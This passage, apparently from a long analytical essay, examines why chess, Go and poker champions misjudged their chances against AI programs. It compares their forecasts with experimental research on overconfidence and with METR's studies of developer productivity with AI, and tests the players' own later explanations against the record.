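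Bettors seem to have paid more attention to the team's overall victory. If they had taken the 2015 margin at face value, allowed for luck in both matches and expected no improvement in the program, they should have given Libratus about an 8% chance. To reach the 17–20% implied by the odds, they had to expect Libratus to be about 3 or 4 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico, or be unsure how much the program had changed.

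They had little evidence on which to base a better estimate. Spice reported that programs by Sandholm and Noam Brown had won the last two annual computer poker competitions and that Libratus was two generations ahead of Claudico. But neither was enough to estimate how many chips Libratus would win from professionals.

An outcome with a 17–20% chance is not very surprising, so Libratus's victory alone doesn't show that the odds were wrong. Its margin of victory is much stronger evidence that they were. If bettors were sure that the program had improved by 3 or 4 big blinds, they should have given it less than one chance in a thousand of winning by 14.7 big blinds or more. If they expected no improvement on average but thought a change of 8 either way was quite possible, the chance rises to about one in a hundred.

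## Experiments on how well skilled players judge their own chances

Lee Sedol's forecast of a 5–0 or 4–1 win was wrong by at least about 355 rating points, going by DeepMind's later ratings. If Levy did expect to lose 0–4 to Deep Thought, he believed he was about 290 points weaker. Psychologists and economists have measured how far skilled people misjudge their own ability, so these two forecasts can be compared with ordinary overconfidence.

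### Players who know their own ratings

Tournament chess players tend to overestimate their strength, even though their public ratings change with their results and should make overconfidence hard to sustain. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament play. On average, the players put their true strength 89 points above their official ratings, which implies an expected score of 0.63 instead of 0.50 against an opponent with the same rating. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

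A rating takes time to catch up with an improving player, so some of the overconfident players could have been right about their strength. But a year later, only 11.3% of them had reached the rating they had claimed, and a few of those probably got there by luck.

Patrick Heck, the lead researcher, says in APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* that he would not feel good about a match against someone rated 89 points above him. But an error of that size is only a quarter of Lee's error. A player who imagines an 89-point lead over an equally strong opponent would estimate a 38% chance of winning a five-game match 5–0 or 4–1, which is too low to predict those scores.

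Higher-rated players also overestimated themselves less, and the top-rated players were calibrated. If the same is true of world champions, Lee should have judged his own strength accurately, and he would have predicted 5–0 only against a much weaker opponent.

Levy's prediction of a 0–4 loss doesn't follow from these results either. By his 1978 rating, he was fewer than 200 points behind Deep Thought, and a player that far behind has at most about a 31% chance of losing all four games. But he had long been away from serious competition, which was a good reason to be more pessimistic than his old rating implied.

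The players in the survey judged themselves against other people, on a scale they had used for years. Lee also had to judge AlphaGo, and nobody outside DeepMind could measure where it stood on that scale. If top players judge themselves well, Lee is more likely to have misjudged the machine than himself.

### Paying players to predict their own results

The chess players faced no penalty for a wrong survey answer, so they may have been boasting a little. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, paid players for accurate forecasts at two poker tournaments in a California casino in 2004 and a chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, in 2005. Before play began, they asked each player what percentage of the field would finish below him or her. In Sintra, a forecast within one percentage point of the result earned €10, and one that was off by four or more earned nothing.

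Players in all three tournaments were too optimistic on average. The 122 poker players in the first tournament overestimated their position by 10 percentage points, the 116 in the second by 7, and the 60 chess players also by 7. But the chess players could roughly predict how they would place, and their forecasts accounted for 39% of the variation in results. The poker players' forecasts accounted for less than 1% and were no better than random guesses.

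At the second poker tournament, Park and Santos-Pinto also let players choose between $2 for certain and a bet that paid 200/(100 − c) dollars if they outlasted c percent of the field. A player whose finishing place was pure chance would win that bet with probability (100 − c)/100, so every bet would pay $2 on average. Of the 140 players who chose, 48 took the boldest bet, $20 for finishing in the top tenth, and six of them won it. The average payment was $2.01, almost the same as the certain $2. The chess players earned an average of €1.65, compared with the €1 they would have averaged by chance.

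Stronger chess players made better forecasts here too. The typical error fell by about three percentage points for every extra 100 rating points, after allowing for tournament experience. The highest rating in the tournament was 2441, and the trend can't continue up to a champion's rating, because extending it to Kasparov's 2820 gives an error below zero.

Someone forecasting from these figures would expect both Lee and Levy to be slightly too hopeful. Lee was too hopeful by far more than that, and the forecast is in the wrong direction for a player who expects to lose every game. The size of the bias may also be unreliable, because the payments were small and about a third of the chess players did not answer the survey. If those players were the modest ones, the whole field may have had little bias.

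The organizers in Sintra posted everyone's rating at the door, and the players estimated very accurately what share of the field was rated below them. But they gave this estimate too little weight when they forecast their own results. Lee also didn't use what DeepMind had published about how much AlphaGo gained from practising against itself.

*Unskilled and optimistic*, a later paper on overconfident predictions, describes Park and Santos-Pinto's study as the only earlier one in which people fully aware of their own skill predicted future results. Workplaces provide some similar evidence. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) compared managers' forecasts of their results in repeated tournaments with forecasts based on their past results, and found that 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Managers with long experience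 were about as overconfident as the rest.

### Overestimation and overplacement

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student who answered three questions correctly believes she answered five. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student expects the best score in the class and comes in the middle. Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is accurate.

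People often overestimate their scores on the same tasks where they believe they are worse than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students preparing for a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Since either student could win, the average should have been close to 50%.

Moore and Healy explain this by how much people know. After a task, people have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did. They make up for it by relying partly on what they expected beforehand. In simplified form,

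estimate = w × earlier expectation + (1 − w) × new evidence

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is poorer. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and w is 0.1 for one's own score and 0.4 for other people's. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, each person's estimate is 8.6 for themselves and 7.4 for the others. They underestimate their own score and still think they did better than everyone else. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, the estimates are 1.4 and 2.6, so people overestimate their own score and think they did worse than the rest.

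To test the theory, Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as science, films and sport, and paid them for accurate estimates as well as good scores. The participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table shows the average errors in the estimates they made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers. Negative overplacement means that people ranked themselves too low.

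| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The participants did not get steadily better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds, although they learned the correct answers after each quiz.

Lee's situation resembled the easy quiz. Professionals had always beaten Go programs easily, so he expected any program to be weak, and five games by an older version of AlphaGo were poor evidence of the new one's strength. His estimate should therefore have fallen between the level of the weak programs he was used to and AlphaGo's real strength, which would make him overplace himself. The theory accounts for the direction of the error in his 5–0 prediction but not its size, which depends on how much weight he gave his old expectation.

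For Levy in 1989, the match was more like the hard quiz. A player who expects to struggle, and who knows his own weaknesses better than the machine's, is likely to be too pessimistic about how he compares with it, which makes a forecast of 0–4 more likely. But Levy did lose 0–4, so if he made that forecast, it was correct rather than too pessimistic.

A writer can also easily fit the theory to a match once the forecast is known, by calling the task easy if the player was confident and hard if he wasn't. The errors in the table arose after people had taken the quiz. Beforehand, they expected to score 5.36 on average and expected the same of the other person, so they showed no overplacement. The theory applies to champions only if their experience with earlier programs counts as having taken the quiz.

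The results on overprecision apply more directly, because they include forecasts made in advance. Participants gave a probability for every possible score, and Moore and Healy used these to work out the range that each person thought had about a 90% chance of containing the actual score. The ranges from before the quiz contained the actual score only 55% of the time. A champion with the same fault could make a reasonable best guess about a match against a machine and still be far too sure of the result. That would help explain why Lee ruled out losing, but not why his best guess was 5–0 or 4–1.

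### Forgetting who else has entered

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied whether people enter competitions too readily. Each participant had $10 and decided whether to enter a market in which a fixed number of entrants, between two and eight, could succeed. The successful entrants shared $50, with more for those ranked higher. If two could succeed, for instance, the top-ranked entrant received $33 and the next $17. All other entrants lost their $10, and people who stayed out kept theirs. The ranking was random in half the rounds and depended on participants' results on puzzles or a quiz in the other half.

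More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The increase was largest when participants had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. Each volunteer seemed to forget that the others had signed up for the same reason and were probably good at quizzes too. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

Champions could make a similar mistake about the programs that challenge them. DeepMind approached Lee only after AlphaGo had beaten a professional, so he was not facing a typical Go program. Developers usually challenge a champion when they think they have a chance, so Lee should have treated the invitation as evidence of AlphaGo's strength. It was weak evidence, since Chinook's team in 1992 and IBM in 1996 had also challenged champions and lost. It should have made Lee think a 5–0 win was less likely, but it wasn't enough reason to expect a defeat.

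Levy stopped betting on himself in 1984 because he had been watching the machines improve. Neglecting the competition would not produce a forecast like his, because it makes people enter too many contests.

The original finding may also be less general than it looked. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that people entered more when skill mattered. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, the opposite of the original result, mainly because the women among them did worse than the men on a quiz about sport and current events and sensibly stayed out. A further experiment that ranked people by how well they did sums showed neither effect.

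### Growth that compounds

Judging a machine that keeps improving also requires estimating how fast it will improve, and people tend to underestimate growth that compounds. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the values of a pollution index in five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the right figure, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

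This doesn't apply to chess ratings in a simple way, because the ratings of chess programs rose steadily, by about 50 points a year. But an Elo lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so each year's gain multiplied a program's odds of winning by about 1.33.

Suppose a program starts 800 rating points behind a champion and closes the gap by 400 points every eight years. It should score 1% in a match at the start, 9% after eight years and 50% after sixteen. A champion who saw only the first two scores, and assumed they would keep rising at the same rate, would expect the program to need about forty more years to draw level, when it would need only eight.

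Underestimating growth in this way could help explain chess champions' date forecasts, such as Larsen's "maybe in twenty more years" in 1993. It explains Lee's forecast less well, because Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects saw five values, while Lee had seen AlphaGo at only one level of strength and had no series to extend. The error would still push a forecast towards 5–0 and away from 0–4. Levy made the opposite error in 1979, when he expected computers to speed up much more in ten years than they did.

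### Developers who expected too much of AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked skilled people to predict their own results against an AI system and then had them face it. The closest is a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, in which programmers forecast how much AI would help them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI.

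The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Even after finishing the study, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, although the researchers offered them up to $50 for accuracy. Economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers overrated the machine, while Lee underrated his. A champion who made the developers' error would fear the machine too much, and would make a forecast more like Levy's 0–4 than Lee's 5–0. But the developers were working with the machine, so overrating it made them expect to get more done, whereas a champion who overrates an opposing program expects to lose. Lee and the developers both made the forecast that was more pleasant for them, so the trial doesn't rule out wishful thinking as a common cause.

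The developers' forecast was less wrong for later tools. METR (2026) reported in February on a new experiment, begun the previous August, with ten of the original developers and 47 others. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both ranges of uncertainty included no saving. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

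If the estimate for the returning developers is about right, their forecast of 24% was roughly a year early. Kasparov and Larsen erred the other way, expecting machines to take longer to beat people than they did. So skilled people can misjudge the timing in either direction. The developers had used AI tools themselves, while most champions had only played against programs or studied the programs' games.

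In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They forecast that it would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

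## The players' later explanations, tested against the record

Experiments can show how far skilled people usually misjudge themselves, but not why a particular champion did. For that we have the players' own explanations, most of them given after a loss. Kasparov has given more than anyone else, starting on the day of his defeat.

In The Irish Times' *Kasparov gets the blues as super computer outplays him*, Kasparov says, "One man, maybe the best in the world, cracked under the pressure," and adds that this had nothing to do with the computer being unbeatable. He also called the match unfair because he had seen neither the machine's earlier games nor its printouts. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) quotes him as saying, "I lost my fighting spirit." According to Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997), he thought his biggest mistake had been to accept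 IBM's conditions, which included playing on consecutive days. A month later, in a message to his fans quoted in *A Letter from Gary Kasparov*, he gave another reason, saying he was thrown off by moves "which a normal computer would never make".

Nerves and a tiring schedule may explain why Kasparov lost, but not why he expected to win, since he knew the schedule beforehand. He had prepared for a normal computer and thought he had met something else, as he told his fans, and this explains his confidence better.

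### The cheating allegation

Kasparov's suspicions began with the second game. HackerNoon's *Machines that play post deep blue* reports that when asked about human intervention, he brought up the goal that the footballer Diego Maradona scored with his hand against England in 1986 and credited to "the hand of God".

Two of the machine's decisions in that game seemed inconsistent to Kasparov. It had turned down two or three pawns to deny him counterplay, which he considered a human judgement. Later it allowed a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that forces a draw, and he thought no computer searching so deeply could miss one. Human help with the earlier move would explain the difference, but so would a program that judged positions well and had a bug. Feng-hsiung Hsu later attributed the missed draw to a bug.

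In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, a 2024 interview with the chess journalist Peter Doggers, Kasparov complained that IBM never showed him the calculation that led the machine not to take the pawns, and that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor". Doggers objected that this bug could have kept IBM from winning. Kasparov also wondered how the team had known what he would play in the sixth game, since Miguel Illescas had said they looked at the position that morning. Doggers answered that Hsu and Joel Benjamin both said the winning sacrifice had been added to the opening book weeks earlier, and that Illescas had since agreed with Benjamin.

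By then Kasparov had withdrawn the accusation. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he writes that he had always answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue cheated, but "my answer is now 'no'". Schaeffer (2017), in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, was surprised by how often Kasparov apologizes in the book. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, a review in strategy+business, focuses more on his detailed suspicions about spying and "human intervention". Both descriptions can be accurate, and the 2024 interview suggests that Kasparov was never fully convinced of his "no".

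Nothing he has cited shows that a person chose any of the computer's moves. His opinion of computers in 1997 could still have been correct if someone did, but otherwise a computer had played in a way he thought computers couldn't.

### Hindsight, pride and new interests

People who know how something ended often remember having expected it. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that by 1998 it was clear that computer superiority "had always been just a matter of time". It had not been clear to him in 1989, when he said "never". The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* reports that in *Deep Thinking* he remembered predicting the 4–2 score of the 1996 match. He may well have done so, but this exact score, like Levy's prediction of 0–4 against Deep Thought, comes from the player's own account years after the match.

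Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue has also changed with his circumstances. He wrote in *Time* in 1997, while asking for a rematch, that its play in the second game could earn IBM's team a Nobel Prize. In 2002, when he was disputing Kramnik's claim that Fritz was stronger, he called some of Deep Blue's play close to perfection. In 2019 he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Garry Kasparov* that modern programs would laugh at the games, and in 2024 he told Doggers that he and Deep Blue had both played "very poorly". Some of this change is honest correction, because better programs found mistakes that commentators had missed in 1997. But praising the machine made his defeat easier to excuse while people still argued about it.

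He now has other reasons to tell the story. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, describes himself as the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era, and argues that democracies need a hopeful vision of the technology. In 1997 he needed the defeat to have been avoidable, but now it helps his argument if the defeat was inevitable and he has accepted it.

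Lee Sedol explained much less. During the match, he admitted that he had underestimated AlphaGo. After the last game, Janjevic reported, he said that the program was still at a level humans could challenge and that "the humans still have a good chance". When he retired in November 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even the best human player was no longer at the top, because there was now an entity that nobody could defeat. This explains his retirement but not his prediction that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

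The most credible admission came from Jimmy Chou, a poker player, who said with eleven days still left to play that his team had underestimated Libratus. He did not yet know the final result and had little to gain from saying so.

The players and their defenders offer five explanations for the failed forecasts. If true, each implies that players would have behaved in a certain way, so we can test it without relying on anyone's memory.

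### The player judged an old version of the machine

Kasparov, Lee and the poker professionals had all seen an earlier program but not the one they were about to play. If that caused their errors, players who know the current version should forecast well, and those who don't should change their minds quickly once they play against it.

Lee's case fits the explanation best. By the later ratings, his forecast was reasonable for the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, and he lowered his estimate of his chances to 50–50 after one game against the March 2016 version.

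Kasparov's sixth game in 1997 is a less direct example. Without recent Deep Blue games to study, his team had used a different program as a stand-in. Doggers quotes the chess master Malcolm Pein as saying that the team was convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a commercial program, and asked him to buy a copy. Kasparov didn't remember the program's name, but he remembered seeing the knight retreat in the position from game six during his preparation. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight instead.

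An article reposted by Afflictor as *Today, Those Aspects Seem To Loom Larger Than The Technological Achievement* argues that IBM tricked Kasparov into underestimating Deep Blue by playing down its abilities. But IBM had announced that Deep Blue's speed had doubled, and Kasparov knew he had no games to study. He told Doggers that he had insisted on seeing its games and that IBM had agreed, but that the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue played none. "Professionally, that was very stupid of me," he said. If he remembers this correctly, he understood the danger of judging Deep Blue by an old version and went ahead anyway.

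Kasparov's mistaken forecast in 2002 is harder to blame on a hidden version of the program. Before Kramnik played Fritz in Bahrain, Kasparov told ChessBase that he would accept nothing less than a convincing win from Kramnik, whose victory he called "actually pre-decided". The match ended in a draw. Kramnik was to practise for at least a month against the exact version he would face, and anyone could buy the program. However, Kasparov was forecasting someone else's result, and he had a motive to belittle the challenge because Kramnik had taken his title two years earlier.

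Jason Les is a different kind of exception. He knew no more about Libratus than Lee did about the new AlphaGo, but he said the result was hard to predict. Players who haven't seen the current version of a program have good reason to be uncertain, but they don't have to assume that little has changed.

### The player thought strong play needed intuition

Champions experience their best moves as judgement rather than calculation, so it was natural for them to think a machine without judgement would stay weaker. In *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (2017), Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue had proved machines could surpass people at tasks "we had long assumed were unique to our developed brains". Two years later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said it had been "our mistake" to treat chess as the height of intellectual activity.

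We would expect a player who held this belief to respect a machine's tactics but be astonished when it played a quiet positional move or gave up material for a long-term advantage. Kasparov reacted this way in 1997. The bishop move in the second game shook him far more than any combination would have, and he told Doggers about the sacrifice that beat him in the sixth, "I just believed it would never take on e6."

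The statistician Nate Silver explains Kasparov's collapse differently. He says a bug made Deep Blue play a senseless rook move at the end of the first game, and Kasparov mistook it for extremely deep calculation and lost his nerve. Collins (2017) reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov rejects this. Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing, and that it was the second game that upset him. His version fits his 1997 complaints better, since they were about the second game.

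The poker professionals don't fit this explanation, since Les expected as early as 2015 that computers would "eventually crush us". Lee's February forecast doesn't fit well either, because the reasons he gave were AlphaGo's published games and how little time was left to improve it. He began talking about intuition the day before the match.

This belief is also hard to refute because people can change what they count as intelligence. In 1989 Kasparov put chess on the human side, along with writing novels and conducting interviews. In a 2026 interview for *The Washington Post*, the journalist Damir Marusic asked whether recent advances had changed his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Kasparov replied that the last six months had increasingly confirmed it, according to a translation by the Greek broadcaster Skai. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*,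 gives part of the answer in English. There Kasparov counts chess among the things that "turn out to be relatively easy for machines", and walking and recognizing faces among the hard ones. He has kept the distinction but moved chess to the machines' side, so his view no longer implies anything about who will win a match.

### The player expected to find weaknesses during the match

Kasparov lost the first game in 1996, then scored four points in the next five games. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he called the loss a critical wake-up call, studied the program's play and used the weaknesses he found to win three games. The humans did something similar to Claudico in 2015, and Levy had done it throughout his career. A player with this experience could reasonably expect to find an unknown machine's weaknesses during the match.

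Such a player would stay calm after an early loss and become discouraged only when the weaknesses stopped appearing. The team that faced Libratus behaved this way. Les planned "maximum exploitation" of flaws he had not yet found, and Chou had "high hopes" even on days when the team was losing. Those hopes faded when the flaws the team discovered were gone by the next morning.

Lee did nearly the opposite. He had never thought about losing the first game, and when he lost it, he immediately cut his forecast to even chances. A player who was counting on learning during the match would have expected a bad start and reacted less to it.

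Kasparov's second match is a mixed case. His strategy relied on weaknesses he already believed the machine had, and it worked in the first game. After that, he wrote in *Time*, he was unprepared for "a totally new kind of intellectual challenge". He had relied on the machine's past mistakes, but its team remembered them too. After the 1996 match, Hsu had told *Scientific American* that Kasparov had perhaps lost the first game because he lacked experience with machines, and that Hsu's own team had lost the last two because it lacked experience, but both sides could correct their inexperience.

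Kasparov himself helped Deep Blue's team make the next machine harder to beat by the same means. He told Doggers that after the 1996 match he went to IBM's laboratory, lectured on the match and discussed his impressions with the team. He regarded the matches as a scientific experiment, but said that helping the team was "not very professional" because he was sure they had used some of his advice.

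### Confidence was part of competing, or of selling the match

A champion has reasons to sound sure of winning whatever the evidence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kasparov said that "fear of mistake guarantees mistakes" and that choosing a move at the top level takes full confidence that it will work. Someone who has thought this way for twenty years may be unable to stop at a press conference. Money is another reason. The 1997 match paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser, so Kasparov was guaranteed more for playing than the extra $300,000 he could earn by winning, and a close or dramatic contest was good for everyone involved.

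If the confidence was only for show, players would have sounded more confident in front of a crowd than when speaking carefully, and they would have prepared as if they might lose. Ke Jie boasted on social media that AlphaGo would not beat him, but he told reporters his chances were only 60%. Anyone who knew only the boast would think him a much worse forecaster than he was.

Lee gave no such sign of private doubt. His preparation was light, and after the first loss he said he had never imagined losing. He may have exaggerated his surprise, but if he had secretly expected trouble, he could easily have saved face by saying so.

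Sounding confident isn't always the best way to publicize a match, either. In 2002 Kramnik called his match with Fritz a hard challenge, and said that if he lost, people might believe computers were superior. Kasparov called that second remark "just a promotional trick" to make the result seem more important than it was. Whether or not he was right about Kramnik, a match sells better if the machine might win, so a player who wants to sell tickets should sometimes sound worried. That makes forecasts of 5–0 hard to explain as advertising.

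A more plausible version is that champions believe what they say because believing it helps them play. We can't distinguish this from ordinary overconfidence using records of their statements. Levy comes closest to a counterexample, since he was confident enough to bet on himself but stopped betting when the machines became too good.

### The forecast was reasonable and the result partly luck

Kramnik thinks Kasparov was right to expect to win the 1997 match. In his foreword to the book by Müller and Schaeffer, he writes that he is "absolutely convinced" Kasparov was still a much stronger player than Deep Blue. He blames the loss on bad luck, lost nerves and the publicity, which distracted Kasparov but not the machine. As evidence, he says that Fritz, running on a laptop, had seemed to him a better player than Deep Blue. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, even in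 positions that called for deep calculation, where Deep Blue's speed should have helped most. He couldn't understand how Kasparov had lost.

If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and everything else had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If he had also found the win he told Doggers he missed in the fifth, he would have won. In *How Kasparov lost*, Keene (1997) wrote that Kasparov had "defeated himself" by letting the machine's calculating ability overawe him.

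If Kramnik is right, Kasparov should have done at least as well against later programs of similar strength. Kasparov drew matches against Deep Junior and Deep Fritz in 2003, and he told Doggers that neither program was inferior to Deep Blue. Kramnik also drew in 2002. These results support the view that the best humans were still about level with Deep Blue, or slightly better, more than the claim that Kasparov was "much stronger". A larger lead would also mean that Kasparov needed worse luck to lose. He would have lost such a match about 23% of the time with a lead of 43 rating points, but only about 3% of the time with a lead of 163.

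Kramnik also counts nerves as bad luck, but a forecaster should include them in the estimate, because people tire and lose heart and a computer does not. Kasparov has come to agree. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he says that machines win because they have a "steady hand" and that the pressure on a human opponent is "simply unbearable". Frederic Friedel, one of his assistants in New York, had already made one of the best forecasts from the human side in 1997, when he told Sports Illustrated that the computer would be unbeatable in five or ten years. Friedel said Kasparov would understand much more about chess but would still lose because he would make mistakes.

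Bad luck could explain why Kasparov lost after predicting a narrow win. It is a much less likely explanation for Lee's loss. If he had been as much stronger than AlphaGo as his forecast implied, he would have lost 4–1 or worse less than 4% of the time, and the next version of AlphaGo went on to win sixty games in a row against professionals. Luck can't explain the result of the Libratus match, because the players had agreed to play 120,000 hands specifically to reduce its effect.

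### Whether better information corrected the error

If ignorance was the main problem, players should have made better forecasts as they learned more about the machines. They did, but the improvement depended on the kind of information they received.

Lee learned how AlphaGo worked from a lecture the day before his match. He accepted that it might have acquired something like human intuition, the lack of which he had just called the main obstacle for machines. Yet he only went from predicting 5–0 or 4–1 to thinking that 5–0 was unlikely. A single game then changed his forecast much more than the lecture had. He could learn what sort of program he was facing from a description of two neural networks, but he only knew how to judge its strength from its moves.

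Even after five games, Lee Sedol corrected only part of his error. When he said that humans still had a good chance, he was being optimistic about the AlphaGo he had just played. A player of his rating would win a five-game match against that version about 8% of the time. He also wrongly assumed, as he had in February, that the program would not improve.

Levy had far more information, collected over two decades of tournaments, wagers and games. From it he learned that an electronic champion was not science fiction, and when to stop betting on himself. But he still forecast Kasparov's results badly. In 1989 he predicted that the world champion would lose to a machine in 2014, and in 1996 he thought Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0. One likely reason is that he had measured the machines by playing them as they rose through his own range of strength, but could judge the gap between himself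 and Kasparov only from general impressions of what great players can do.

Kasparov also had plenty of evidence before 1997, including a match he lost to a program in 1994 with 25 minutes for each side. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he and other players made "a very important psychological mistake" by blaming such losses on the short time limit and assuming that they would not make the same errors in a longer game. With more time they still made errors, and the machine had more time too. Their theory was partly right, since people did score better in slow games, which is why players could use it to excuse so many defeats.

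Kasparov's defeat did make him more careful about his own chances. Before playing Deep Junior in 2003, he said only that he hoped to play better, though less than a year earlier he had called Kramnik's victory over Fritz certain. In 2017 he discussed whether Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, could win at least one of ten games against the best computer. He put Carlsen's chance below 50%, but called it decent and "not slim to none". By his own later estimate, the computers were about 600 rating points ahead. The Elo formula gives a player that far behind 3% of the points. Even if all those points came from wins, Carlsen would have only about a 27% chance of winning at least one of the ten games. Most of the points would come from draws, so his real chance would be much smaller.
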